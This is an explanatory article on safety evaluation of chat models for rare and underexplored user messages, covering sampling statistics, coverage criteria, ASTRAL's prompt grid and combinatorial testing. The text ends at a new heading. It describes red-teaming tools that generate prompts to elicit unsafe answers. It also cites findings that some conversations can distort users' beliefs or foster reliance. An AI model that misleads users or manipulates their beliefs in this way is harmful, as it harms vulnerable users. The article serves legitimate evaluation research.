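# Testing conversational AI on rare and underexplored kinds of user message

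## Rare and underexplored messages, and how an average score can hide them

A chat model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers a person's written messages. Companies and outside researchers test these models for safety by sending them messages and checking the answers, but no test can include everything that people will write. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that a test set usually has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Testing on rare and underexplored messages is the branch of safety evaluation that covers messages a small test set tends to leave out, either because few people send them or because nobody thought to try them.

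The basic unit of a test is a conversation prefix, also called a prompt, which is everything in a conversation up to and including the user message that the model must answer. It may be a single line or a hundred exchanges followed by a new question. The model writes the next answer, and a grader, which can be a person or another model, labels it as acceptable or as a given kind of failure. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of grading, so that different people can run the same test on different models. Most benchmarks end in an aggregate score, which averages the results over the whole set, such as "acceptable answers to 95% of prompts". In red teaming, people or other models deliberately try to make a model fail, and they can change tactics as they go. This produces examples of failure, but not an estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter one.

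Even expert graders disagree, and any score based on their judgments reflects that disagreement. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to people in serious distress and agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

People usually want a score to describe how a model performs on the deployment distribution, which is the mix of conversations it receives in real use, with each kind in its real proportion. A benchmark represents that mix only if its prompts come in the same proportions. Many benchmarks do not aim for this, because their makers choose topics that seem important or that are easy to grade.

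### Message types

To say what a test set leaves out, we need names for the different types of message. A message type is a class of user messages grouped by purpose, the user's situation, form or place in the conversation.

Message types can be defined by the user's purpose, such as asking a chatbot whom to vote for. They can also be defined by the user's situation, meaning who is writing and in what state. In one example that OpenAI published, the user says that aircraft are hovering over the house and stealing thoughts, and begs for a way to make it stop. The user asks for help with aircraft, but a good answer depends on recognising possible psychosis. Types can also be defined by form, which covers language, spelling, length and layout. The same question in Spanish, or with half its words misspelled, is a different type from the tidy English version. Types can also be defined by place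 in the conversation, so an opening message differs from one that comes after many exchanges. OpenAI built a separate test set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on them.

A message usually belongs to several types. The message about the aircraft comes late in a long conversation, so it falls under both situation and place. OpenAI notes that some messages show signs of more than one risk, so adding up the shares of its categories to get a total would count those messages more than once.

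### Rare, underexplored, adversarial and out-of-distribution

People often confuse rare, underexplored, adversarial and out-of-distribution messages. A rare type makes up a small share of the messages a deployed model receives, which can be checked in usage records. An underexplored type has few or no examples in existing tests, however common it is in real use. An adversarial message is written to make the model fail. An out-of-distribution message is unlike the model's training data, which outsiders can seldom check because most companies keep that data private.

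Google's guide for developers, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, merges the four. It advises developers to make standard test sets mirror real use and to fill adversarial sets with whatever is likely to draw a problematic answer. The adversarial sets are also meant to show how the model behaves on out-of-distribution examples and edge cases, and the guide recommends that test data include uses that are uncommon but possible. These are sensible things to test, but combining them makes the results hard to interpret. A failure on a cunning attack shows what a determined attacker can get out of the model, while a failure on an innocent message of a rare type means that some users will get the bad answer without trying.

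The word "adversarial" also has more than one meaning. Google calls a harmless-looking question "implicitly adversarial" if it touches on health, religion or money. OpenAI describes its hard mental-health conversations as adversarially selected, meaning that testers picked the ones most likely to go wrong, but the person who hears aircraft stealing thoughts isn't attacking anyone. It is clearer to use "adversarial" only for the writer's intent, and to say separately when a tester chose a message for its difficulty.

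Suicidal intent is the standard example of a type that is rare but well tested. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It had long measured safety on this subject before each release, and its evaluation at that date held more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Emotional reliance, where a user seems attached to the model at the expense of other people, was about as rare, at 0.03% of messages. But OpenAI added it to its standard safety tests for new models only then, along with mental-health emergencies other than suicide. On the new evaluations, the previous version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 77% of the suicide and self-harm conversations, 50% of those on emotional reliance and 27% of those on other severe mental-health symptoms. One would expect this order if developers fix what they routinely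 measure, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI chose each set for its difficulty and the three may not be equally hard.

It is harder to document a common type of message that nobody has tested, because companies rarely publish their test sets alongside their usage figures. It is easy to construct an example for a single benchmark. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reported OpenAI data in which practical advice made up 28.1% of requests and coding help 4.6%. A benchmark of only programming tasks would therefore examine a small category closely and omit one six times its size. Anyone who calls a type of message underexplored therefore needs to specify which tests they mean.

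A message can be out-of-distribution without being adversarial. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that when the French government called a snap election that summer, the company's model, Claude, had training data only up to April and could not give accurate information about the new dates. A French voter who asked when to vote was asking a plain question, and probably a common one in those weeks. Other messages are adversarial but well explored, such as the 100,000 queries that Jones and colleagues had a model write to draw out instructions for making dangerous substances.

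Jones and colleagues use "distribution shift" to mean a difference between the queries in a test and the queries in deployment. This is another gap, because a message can be well represented in the training data and still be missing from the test.

### Where the definitions come under strain

**An ordinary question in an unusual context.** *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, for ways the model might weaken users' control over their own beliefs and decisions. In one pattern, people had the model write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, repeatedly asked "what should I say", and appeared to send the text word for word. That question is ordinary at the start of a chat, but at the end of such a conversation it may call for a different answer, perhaps one that hands the decision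 back to the user. Testers therefore have to judge rarity by the whole prefix, because if they collect only final messages they will count "what should I say" as already covered.

A test set can contain many examples of each of two features but none that combine them. If one message in 100 has feature A, one in 100 has feature B, and the two are independent, one in 10,000 has both. The share is even smaller if the features tend not to occur together. Voting questions in Spanish show why this matters, although no published figure gives their share of messages. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The nonprofit's researchers asked four questions in both English and Spanish in three US states. In Spanish, 32% of the responses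 were refusals, errors or blank, compared with 14% in English. Testing voting questions only in English would have missed this difference, as would testing Spanish only on other subjects.

**How rare a type of message is depends on the date and the population.** Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day, a matter of weeks later, the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Questions about voting logistics, such as where and when to vote, account for an unknown part of this tenfold rise. Other subjects also vary with the calendar. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that tax questions fell from 0.34% of Claude conversations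 in April 2026 to 0.14% in May. In eight states that held primary elections in May, the share of political conversations rose from about 0.4% to 0.5%, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later.

The models also do badly on questions about voting logistics. In its October sample, Innovating for the Public Good judged 13.9% of the answers to such questions inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact, and 5.9% bad enough to mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's contained errors or outdated facts. The researchers took their questions word for word from popular Google searches, so unusual phrasing does not explain the errors. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported a study with a much higher figure, nearly a third of voting answers, but that study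 counted incomplete answers along with outdated ones.

Elections are not underexplored, however. In 2024 Anthropic ran more than a dozen rounds of red teaming on them with outside policy experts, and in April 2026 it again described how it measures Claude's handling of election-related risks. A developer can test a type of message repeatedly and still ship a model that answers it wrongly, or can test it for misuse and political bias while the model's information about polling hours goes out of date.

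**A type can be defined as narrowly as one likes.** In Anthropic's October sample, 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections and voting made up 0.51%, requests for advice on whom or what to vote for about 0.01%, and requests that broke the company's election rules about 0.002%. Narrowing the definition is enough to turn a common type into a very rare one, with no change in the users. Thirty yes-or-no features define more than a billion combinations, which is more than one per message on a day with a billion messages. When types are defined that finely, nearly every message is unique and therefore both rare and underexplored, so the two words no longer distinguish some messages from others.

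A message type's measured share depends as much on the counting rule as on how broadly the type is defined. Free Systems used data that assigns each conversation one main topic, and politics accounted for about 0.5% of conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics. Anthropic's figure of 5.75% includes every conversation that touches on political or social matters. The two figures cover different months, but Free Systems expected the November election to raise its own figure only to about 0.7%, so timing can hardly explain a more than tenfold gap.

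There is no natural level of detail for dividing messages into types, so an evaluator has to choose one. Each type should be narrow enough that one standard for a good answer applies throughout it. "Politics" is too broad, because a model that explains a mayor's housing policy well may still give the wrong date for early voting. The evaluator should also fix the boundaries before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could define a type so narrowly that it contains only a single bad answer and report a failure rate of 100%, or so broadly that the same answer barely affects the rate. OpenAI comes fairly close to following both recommendations for mental health. It writes detailed guides to the properties of each kind of sensitive conversation and to the desired answer, and has outside experts review the definitions. It still warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines those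 guides.

### Measured shares of rare types

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates remain among the few public figures on users in crisis. They put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported that 0.076% of Claude conversations had potential for severe "reality distortion", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. About one conversation in 300 showed evidence that the user was severely vulnerable. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a random sample of 1,000 from the same pool would contain no example.

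| Type | Share | Unit and source | Chance of none in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break election rules | 0.002% | US Claude.ai conversations (Anthropic) | 98% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | US Claude.ai conversations (Anthropic) | 90% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | ChatGPT messages (OpenAI) | 90% |
| Possible emotional reliance on the model | 0.03% | ChatGPT messages (OpenAI) | 74% |
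| Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | ChatGPT messages (OpenAI) | 61% |
| Potential for severe reality distortion | 0.076% | Claude.ai conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | 47% |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 0.33% | Claude.ai conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | 4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Reality distortion depends partly on what the model answered, so it is not purely a type of user message. A conversation also contains many messages, and a user can have many conversations in a week, but OpenAI needs only one of those conversations to count the user. This is one reason the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages.

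A type of message can make up a fair share of all messages even if few users send it. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that less than 2% of teenagers interact with the chatbot for over three hours straight. If 2% did so every day, their three hours would come to 3.6 minutes each when spread over all teenage users, about a quarter of the daily average. The real fraction may be far lower, because OpenAI's figure doesn't show how often these sessions happen.

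Rare messages are also hard to count. Companies find them with automated classifiers, and OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 100 of a million messages show signs of psychosis, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest will flag 99 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. The raw count would give a share of 0.11%, eleven times the true figure. Halving the false-alarm rate would cut the measured share by nearly half, even with the same messages. An analyst can correct for false alarms, but only as well as the false-alarm rate is known. For shares near 0.01%, the order of magnitude is therefore more reliable than the exact figure.

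Small counts also cause problems. If all 250,000 conversations in Anthropic's October sample came from the United States, the 0.01% figure would represent about 25 conversations and the 0.002% figure about five. Data on the narrowest types of message may not be published at all. To protect users' privacy, the Anthropic data that Free Systems used leave out any combination of topic, month and place with too few conversations, and three of the eleven states with May primaries dropped out of the comparison for lack of data.

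### Absence and dilution

An aggregate score is a weighted average. If w stands for the share of the test set that belongs to a type, and s for the model's rate of acceptable answers on that type, then

```
aggregate score = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + ... + wk × sk
```

with one term for each of k types that do not overlap. A type can vanish from this sum in two ways. Its weight may be zero because the test set has no example of it, or the weight may be so small that even a terrible s hardly moves the total.

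A test set may contain no examples of a rare type of message. Suppose a type makes up 1 in 10,000 messages, the figure OpenAI gave for messages with signs of psychosis or mania, and a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from real use. The probability that none of them is of that type is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.905, so about nine in ten such test sets would contain no example. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the tester would need about 30,000 prompts. Random sampling from real conversations is the favourable case. If people who write a benchmark's prompts themselves never think of the type, the benchmark will contain no examples of it, however many prompts they write.

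Now suppose the model fails on half of these messages. In a test set that mirrors real use exactly, those failures lower the average by 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.005 percentage points. Fixing the fault completely would raise a score of 95.000% to 95.005%. With 1,000 random prompts and a true success rate of 95%, the standard error from chance alone is about 0.7 percentage points, more than a hundred times the effect. Reducing the standard error to the size of the effect would take about 19 million prompts.

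Even when a test set happens to include this type of message, it reveals little. About one set in ten includes the type, nearly always as a single prompt, and the model passes half of those prompts. The chance that a set contains even one such failure is therefore roughly 5%. That failure would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points and look like any other wrong answer.

An average can also hide poor results on types of message that are less rare than these. In the study by Innovating for the Public Good, 5.1% of answers across all questions contained a clear factual error, while 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The two measures differ slightly, but someone who saw only the overall figure would have little reason to suspect the voting questions. The effect on the average also changes as an election approaches. Suppose a model gets 14% of voting questions wrong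 and, for simplicity, that every conversation about elections is a voting question. At October's share of 0.51%, those errors lower the average by about 0.07 percentage points, and at the Election Day share of 5%, they lower it by 0.7. Average accuracy for users falls even though the model hasn't changed, and a benchmark with fixed proportions would not show the drop.

Companies also collect user ratings, and averages of these can be more misleading because troubling conversations can raise them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline.

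At a billion messages a day, even a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 messages occurs 100,000 times a day. A model that fails on half of these produces 50,000 failures a day, some of them possibly grave. To collect 50 examples by random sampling, a tester would have to draw about half a million messages. In targeted probing, which means testing a model on types chosen because they are rare or underexplored, the tester finds or writes the 50 examples directly. The failure rate on those 50 depends on which examples the tester picked, and it does not show how often the type occurs in real use.

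## Coverage of listed purposes and of combinations of features

A tester who picks messages by hand needs a way to tell which situations the whole test set has reached. The usual measure is coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that the tests exercise at least once:

```
coverage = situations exercised at least once / situations on the list
```

A coverage criterion defines which situations go on a list and when each one counts as exercised. Coverage is the share of listed situations that the tests exercise, so the same tests can give very different results depending on how the list is written. Suppose a tester asks a model four voting questions in English about Texas. If the list contains only those four questions, coverage is 100%. If it includes each question in two languages, it has eight entries and coverage is 50%. If it also includes a version for each of the 50 states,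 it has 400 entries and coverage is 1%.

The criteria in this section need only the text of the messages, so anyone who can use a model can apply them. Criteria based on neurons require access to the model's internal activity.

### Lists of user purposes

The idea of covering listed purposes comes from testing an older kind of chatbot, which handles a few fixed tasks such as booking a room. Developers build these task-oriented agents on platforms such as Google's Dialogflow and the open-source Rasa. They list the intents, or goals a user may have, with sample phrases for each. They also define entities, the kinds of data the agent must pick out of a message (such as the service a customer wants), and the values each entity can take. The software matches an incoming message to an intent and runs the reply that the developers attached to it. Testers can therefore take their list of purposes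 from the agent's design files.

Cañizares, Ávila and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Strategies for the Automated Synthesis of Test Scenarios for Conversational Agents*, noted that there was no established way to measure how much of such a design a test set covered. They proposed coverage criteria and strategies for generating tests that meet them. Some of the strategies aim to keep the test set small. Two of the measures are percentages, which Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues (2025) adopted for their experiment in *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots*. Intent coverage is the share of the agent's intents that the tests trigger at least once. Entity coverage is the share of recognised values that appear in at least one test. Cañizares and colleagues compared their strategies with an existing tool on open-source Dialogflow and Rasa agents, and reported more correct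 tests, higher coverage and less testing time.

Those gains don't show whether tests with higher coverage also find more faults. Rapisarda and colleagues have some evidence on this. They ran three test generators (the existing tools Botium and Charm, and their own, CTG) on seven Dialogflow agents. They planted 97 faults in the agents, for instance by deleting an intent, and counted how many the tests caught.

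| Tool | Tests generated | Intent coverage | Entity coverage | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botium | 525 | 74% | 26% | 47% |
| Charm | 106 | 51% | 26% | 45% |
| CTG | 546 | 74% | 47% | 57% |

Botium covered far more intents than Charm but caught almost the same share of faults. In a shopping agent, Charm's 20 tests covered 36% of the intents and caught 11 of 22 faults, while each of the other tools used 196 tests, covered 91% of the intents and caught 10 faults. CTG had the best entity coverage and caught the most faults overall. Unlike the other tools, it records the agent's actual replies as the expected answers, which makes changes easier to notice. Seven agents are too few to tell whether CTG caught more faults because of its entity coverage or because of these recorded replies.

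The entity column also shows how much coverage depends on what is counted. Botium's tests used all five of the agents' entities at least once, so counting entities would give 100% coverage. The tests used only 9 of the 34 possible values, which gives the 26% in the table.

All three tools often missed the fallback intents, which handle messages that the agent can't understand. The tools build tests from phrases supplied by developers, and those phrases reflect the agent's intended use. As a result, the tools tested unexpected messages least, even where a complete list of purposes existed.

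A tool called Asymob TCG still uses the 2024 criteria. In *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, Clerissi, Micucci and colleagues (2026) plan to compare it with other tools on 45 agents, measuring the share of intents, entities and conversational paths that each tool exercises. Companies that build an agent for known tasks on top of a language model can still use a list of this kind. It guards against what *Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents* calls "intent collapse", where automatically generated tests cluster around the most prominent topic and leave most of the agent's abilities untested.

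A general model such as ChatGPT or Claude has no file of intents, so the evaluator has to write a list of them. Usage data can help, but its categories may be very broad. The Claude data that Free Systems used has 189 topics. A tester could cover them all with one message each, including one on politics, without ever asking when the polls close.

### ASTRAL's grid of features

A list of purposes leaves out how people phrase a message and what state they are in. A grid adds these as features and combines them with purpose. Each combination of feature values is a cell, and coverage is the share of cells with at least one test.

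The clearest example for chat models is in *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for testing whether models give unsafe answers. The tool's coverage matrix crosses three features: 14 safety categories, such as self-harm, financial crime and privacy violation; six writing styles (slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions); and five persuasion techniques, including citing an expert, quoting statistics and presenting a false fact. This gives 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells.

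ASTRAL has GPT-3.5 write three prompts for each cell, or 1,260 in all. The model under test answers every prompt, and GPT-3.5 also labels each answer safe, unsafe or unknown. The grid is meant to correct the uneven coverage of older test sets. Ugarte and colleagues found that one dataset mentioned fentanyl only once in 839 entries about drugs.

They compared three versions of ASTRAL with 1,260 prompts from that older dataset, 90 from each category, on seven models. On five of the models, at least two versions found more than twice as many unsafe answers as the older prompts did. On Llama 3, the best version found only 22% more, and another found slightly fewer (56 against 59).

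It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from the grid. Both sets gave equal space to all 14 categories, so balance between categories can't explain it. But ASTRAL's generator also had 20 example prompts per category that had already drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, and one version could search recent news. No version used the same generator without the grid. The closest comparison is between versions with and without worked examples of the styles and persuasion techniques. Adding these examples raised the number of unsafe answers from 267 to 368 for Mistral and from 216 to 271 for GPT-3.5, but lowered it for three of the seven models, usually slightly. The smallest counts should also be treated with caution, because the grader wrongly flagged about 2.4% of safe answers in a trial. At that rate, 1,260 safe answers would produce about 30 false alarms, more than the 21 failures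 recorded for Llama 2 with one version.

ASTRAL counts a cell as covered once the generator has written prompts for it, without checking that the prompts fit. Among the examples that Ugarte and colleagues print, one cites child psychologists and asks how to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse. Another asks how communities can prevent cruelty to animals. A good model should answer both, so answering them is little evidence of whether it would refuse a dangerous request in the same cell.

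*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes using ASTRAL to test a commercial model before its release, so a grid of 420 cells is manageable in practice, but larger grids soon become impractical. Ugarte and colleagues suggest adding language as a feature, and ten languages would turn 420 cells into 4,200. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight features with five values each give more than 390,000 combinations. At five seconds a test, running each combination once would take over 20 days.

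### How 25 tests cover every pair

Combinatorial testing is the standard way to avoid this growth. The tester covers every combination of a few features at a time instead of every full combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid t-way value combinations that appear in a set, where t is the number of features taken together. When t = 2, the combinations are pairs, such as "Spanish and misspelled". A test set that contains every t-way combination is called a covering array, and ASTRAL offers covering arrays as an option for larger grids.

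A conversation prefix can be described by six features: subject, language, spelling, the user's state of mind, place in the conversation and tone. If each feature has five values, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 full combinations. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six features, and each choice has 25 pairs of values, so there are 375 pairs to cover. Each test has one value for each feature and therefore covers 15 pairs. Covering all 375 takes at least 25 tests, and 25 are enough only if no pair appears twice.

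Such a set exists. Let a and b each run from 0 to 4, which gives 25 tests, and set the six features as follows, keeping only the remainder after division by 5:

```
subject  = a          language      = b
spelling = a + b      state of mind = a + 2b
place    = a + 3b     tone          = a + 4b
```

When a is 2 and b is 3, the test has the values 2, 3, 0, 3, 1 and 4. The values of any two features determine a and b, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one of the 25 tests. Two tests can't share a triple, because they would then share a pair. Each test contains 20 triples, so the set covers 500 different triples.

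| What the criterion counts | Number possible | Covered by the 25 tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Pairs | 375 | 375 | 100% |
| Triples | 2,500 | 500 | 20% |
| Combinations of four | 9,375 | 375 | 4% |
| Combinations of five | 18,750 | 150 | 0.8% |
| Full combinations | 15,625 | 25 | 0.16% |

The design saves work, since 25 tests with random values would cover only about 64% of the pairs on average. But it guarantees coverage only of pairs. If a model fails whenever a message is both in Spanish and misspelled, at least one of the 25 tests is certain to have that combination. If the model fails only when the message is also about voting, the tests may miss the failure, because they include only one in five combinations of three features. Covering all of these takes at least 125 tests, because any three features have 125 possible combinations of values.

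### Whether failures come from a few interacting features

The case for stopping at pairs or triples assumes that no failure depends on a larger combination. According to *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019), if no failure involves more than t parameters, covering all combinations of up to t is effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing. The assumption has decent support for ordinary software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites empirical studies in which tests of two-way to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of failures, but it also warns that a fault may need more parameters than the array covers. Even the software result doesn't justify stopping at pairs, because it includes combinations of up to four, and the 25 tests above cover all the pairs but only 4% of the combinations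 of four.

There is reason to doubt that the result applies to language models. A conventional program may contain a branch that runs whenever two settings coincide, and a bug in that branch will usually show up every time. A language model has no such branch for "Spanish and misspelled". Its answer depends on the exact wording and can vary even when the same message is repeated. A single cell may also cover thousands of quite different messages. *TestifAI* (2026) calls the importance of low-order interactions an assumption of the method, and notes that its existing uses in deep learning aim for diversity and coverage without modelling how interactions affect behaviour.

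Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, provide the most direct test, though on models that answer questions about pictures. They took 1,500 questions and damaged the picture, the wording or both. They varied the kind and strength of the image damage (such as blur) and of the text damage (such as typing errors). With five kinds and four strengths of each, these four factors gave 400 combinations per question. The researchers ran them all on four models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, so they could then check what any smaller test set would have missed.

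Combining changes caused failures that single changes did not. In one case, a slightly blurred picture and a slightly garbled question each left the correct answer, "Black", unchanged, but together they changed it to "Brown". For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed all 40 single-change tests failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of all combined tests failed. A second run reproduced about 90% of the failures, so most were not due to chance.

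Covering pairs worked less well. Of the questions with at least one such failure, sets of 25 tests covering every pair of factor values found 51% to 57%, depending on the model. Random sets of the same size found fewer, 40% to 46%. Trying the strongest damage first found more, 61% to 68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found 66% to 80%. Wan and Wang conclude that covering pairs and discovering failures are "distinct objectives".

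The result is fairly strong evidence against the assumption, at least within this experiment. If a question failed under every combination containing a certain pair of values, any array that covered all pairs would have caught it. The arrays missed over 40% of the affected questions, so many failures must have depended on three or four factors or on the particular edit. Each strength level used one fixed edit per question, so a single badly garbled word may have caused a failure. The study used small models and short factual questions, and no comparable experiment on text-only chat has established how far the finding extends. Until one does, pairwise coverage is a sensible way to choose a small number of tests, but passing them is weak evidence that other combinations are safe.

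### Regions of an embedding space

Instead of naming features, some testers use software to arrange messages by similarity. An embedding turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents a point in a space, where similar texts lie close together. The tester divides the space into regions and measures the share of regions that contain at least one test. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a related method that divides a latent space, a learned map of possible inputs, into regions of equal density and then covers combinations of regions.

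This can reveal that a test set is clustered, even if nobody has thought of the right features to name. But the coverage figure still has a denominator, which now depends on the embedding model, the number of regions and the texts used to draw them. Suppose a tester divides a million real messages into 1,000 regions of 1,000 messages each. If 100 of those messages show signs of psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%, they make up at most a tenth of a region, even if they all fall in the same one. A test message of another type can then make that region count as covered. Regions of 100 messages might isolate the type, but full coverage would then need at least 10,000 tests.

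Sorokin and colleagues use embeddings to remove a generated test if its similarity to another exceeds 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. This saves effort on near-copies, but it might also remove a message in which one changed word calls for a different answer. The tester should also embed the whole conversation up to and including the last message, because that message alone can look ordinary.

### Covering the support or matching real use

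These criteria all concern the support, which is the range of messages that can occur, however rarely. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* contrasts the set theory behind combinatorial testing with the probability theory usual in machine learning. In set terms, all that matters is whether a situation appears in the tests, so a type that makes up one message in 10,000 counts as much as one that makes up a quarter of all messages. But a test set meant to estimate the average over the deployment distribution has to keep the real proportions.

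One test set of moderate size can't both cover rare message types and reflect real use well. Suppose a tester has 1,000 tests and 100 message types. A sample in proportion to real use will probably miss a type with a share of one in 10,000, as calculated earlier. Giving every type ten tests ensures that the rare type is included, but it then makes up 1% of the set, so a plain average gives it 100 times its share of real use.

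The tester can correct the average by weighting each type's result by its real share, if someone has measured the shares, but this makes the estimate less precise. Practical advice made up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests in the OpenAI data mentioned earlier, and if it is one of the 100 types, over a quarter of the weighted average depends on ten tests. If the true success rate is 95% on every type and the other 99 types are equally common, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. A proportional sample of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.7 points, and the tester would need roughly eight times as many evenly spread tests to match it. Keeping two sets is usually better, one to estimate the average and one to cover the range, without reporting the second set's failure rate as if it described ordinary use. The 1,260 prompts in ASTRAL are spread equally across its cells because the design requires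 it, and they are not meant to show how often users write each kind of message.

### What full coverage can hide

A test set can cover every item on a list that omits the most dangerous type of message. None of ASTRAL's 14 categories is about delusions, so a tester could fill all 420 cells without sending a message like the one about aircraft stealing thoughts. Adding more tests within those cells won't fix the omission. Adding delusions as a fifteenth category lowers coverage from 100% to 93% until someone writes tests for it, even though the list is more complete. Gaps can also occur within a cell. A cell for drugs counts as covered whichever drug the prompt mentions, so a tester could fill it without mentioning fentanyl.

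The best reply to this objection is to revise the list using real traffic. A company can sort a sample of conversations into the listed types, keep a category for messages that fit none of them, and have people read what ends up there. It can also publish the share of traffic that fits no entry, as an indication of how complete the list is. This helps with types common enough to appear in the sample, but a reader who sees a single example of a much rarer type might well take it for an oddity. Past traffic also can't include situations that haven't arisen yet. Statistical estimates can suggest how much is missing but not what it is, so each revision weakens the objection without removing it.

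Merging cells also raises coverage without adding a test. If a tester writes one prompt for each pairing of category and style in ASTRAL's grid, the 84 prompts cover 20% of the 420 cells. If the tester then drops persuasion technique from the grid, the same prompts cover 100%. Dropping a feature may be reasonable, for instance if earlier tests found that it made no difference. As with the boundaries of message types, the evaluator should decide in advance which features to drop. The evaluator should also report coverage at several levels of detail, as the table of the 25 tests does. Readers who see 100% for pairs beside 0.16% for full combinations are unlikely to confuse the two.

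The most common mistake is probably to treat a covered cell as safe. The elicitation probability of a message is the chance that it draws a given behaviour when the model answers once. If that probability is 10% for an unsafe answer, a single test misses the fault 90% of the time, and three tests all miss it 73% of the time. Even if all three tests pass, the failure rate could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. The tester needs 29 tests per cell for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at a 10% rate, or 12,180 tests across ASTRAL's 420 cells.

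Those 29 tests can repeat one message or use 29 different ones. Repeating a message measures only that message's elicitation probability, while using different messages measures how the model behaves across the cell, as far as the messages represent it, and catches faults that depend on a particular phrasing. A tester who can't do both should usually vary the message, then repeat any that produced a doubtful answer. It also makes sense to run more tests in cells where a single bad answer could kill someone, rather than the same number in every cell.

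A grid that crosses a message's place in the conversation with its purpose will include impossible combinations, such as an opening message that complains about the model's previous answer. If these count toward the total, coverage can never reach 100%, and an automatic generator may write nonsense to fill them. Testers use rules called constraints to exclude invalid combinations before the count. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 34 of 36 combinations remain valid. Sorokin and colleagues, testing an assistant for drivers, remove the choice of food when the user is looking for a car repair shop.

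Constraints on combining features are risky when they exclude messages that are merely unusual. For example, Sorokin and colleagues suggest ruling out requests that are both polite and very directive, but people do write "please just give me the address now, thank you", and targeted probing is supposed to reach rare combinations like this. A constraint should exclude a combination only if no user could write a message that fits it, and the tester should publish the excluded combinations so that others can look for real messages that fit them.

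## Coverage measured from the model's internal activity

Lists of purposes and grids of features cover only what their makers thought to include. Another approach is to measure how much of the model's internals a test set activates. The idea comes from software testing, where developers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run, because a test can't reveal a bug in code it doesn't run.

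Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because a network runs much the same code whatever the input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that in most of the systems they tested, a single random input reached 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from other units and outputs a number of its own, called its activation. Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of code:

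```
neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds t in at least one test / all neurons
```

The tester chooses the threshold t. Suppose a network has ten neurons. If one test activates three of them and another activates four, including two that the first test missed, coverage is 50%.

Pei and colleagues worked mostly with image classifiers and wanted to reach rare cases. In their example, a network mistakes a face for a car when its neurons for "nose" and "red" are both highly active. Few photos show a red nose, so random testing will probably miss the fault. But the formula counts each neuron separately, so a photo of a red car and a photo of an ordinary face would cover both neurons without activating both at once.

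DeepXplore found thousands of errors, including a steering system that turned the wrong way when the picture was slightly darker. But it also searched for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, so these errors don't show how much coverage contributed. In 2022, *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* cited existing doubts that raising neuron coverage was a meaningful aim.

### Cost and wording in language models

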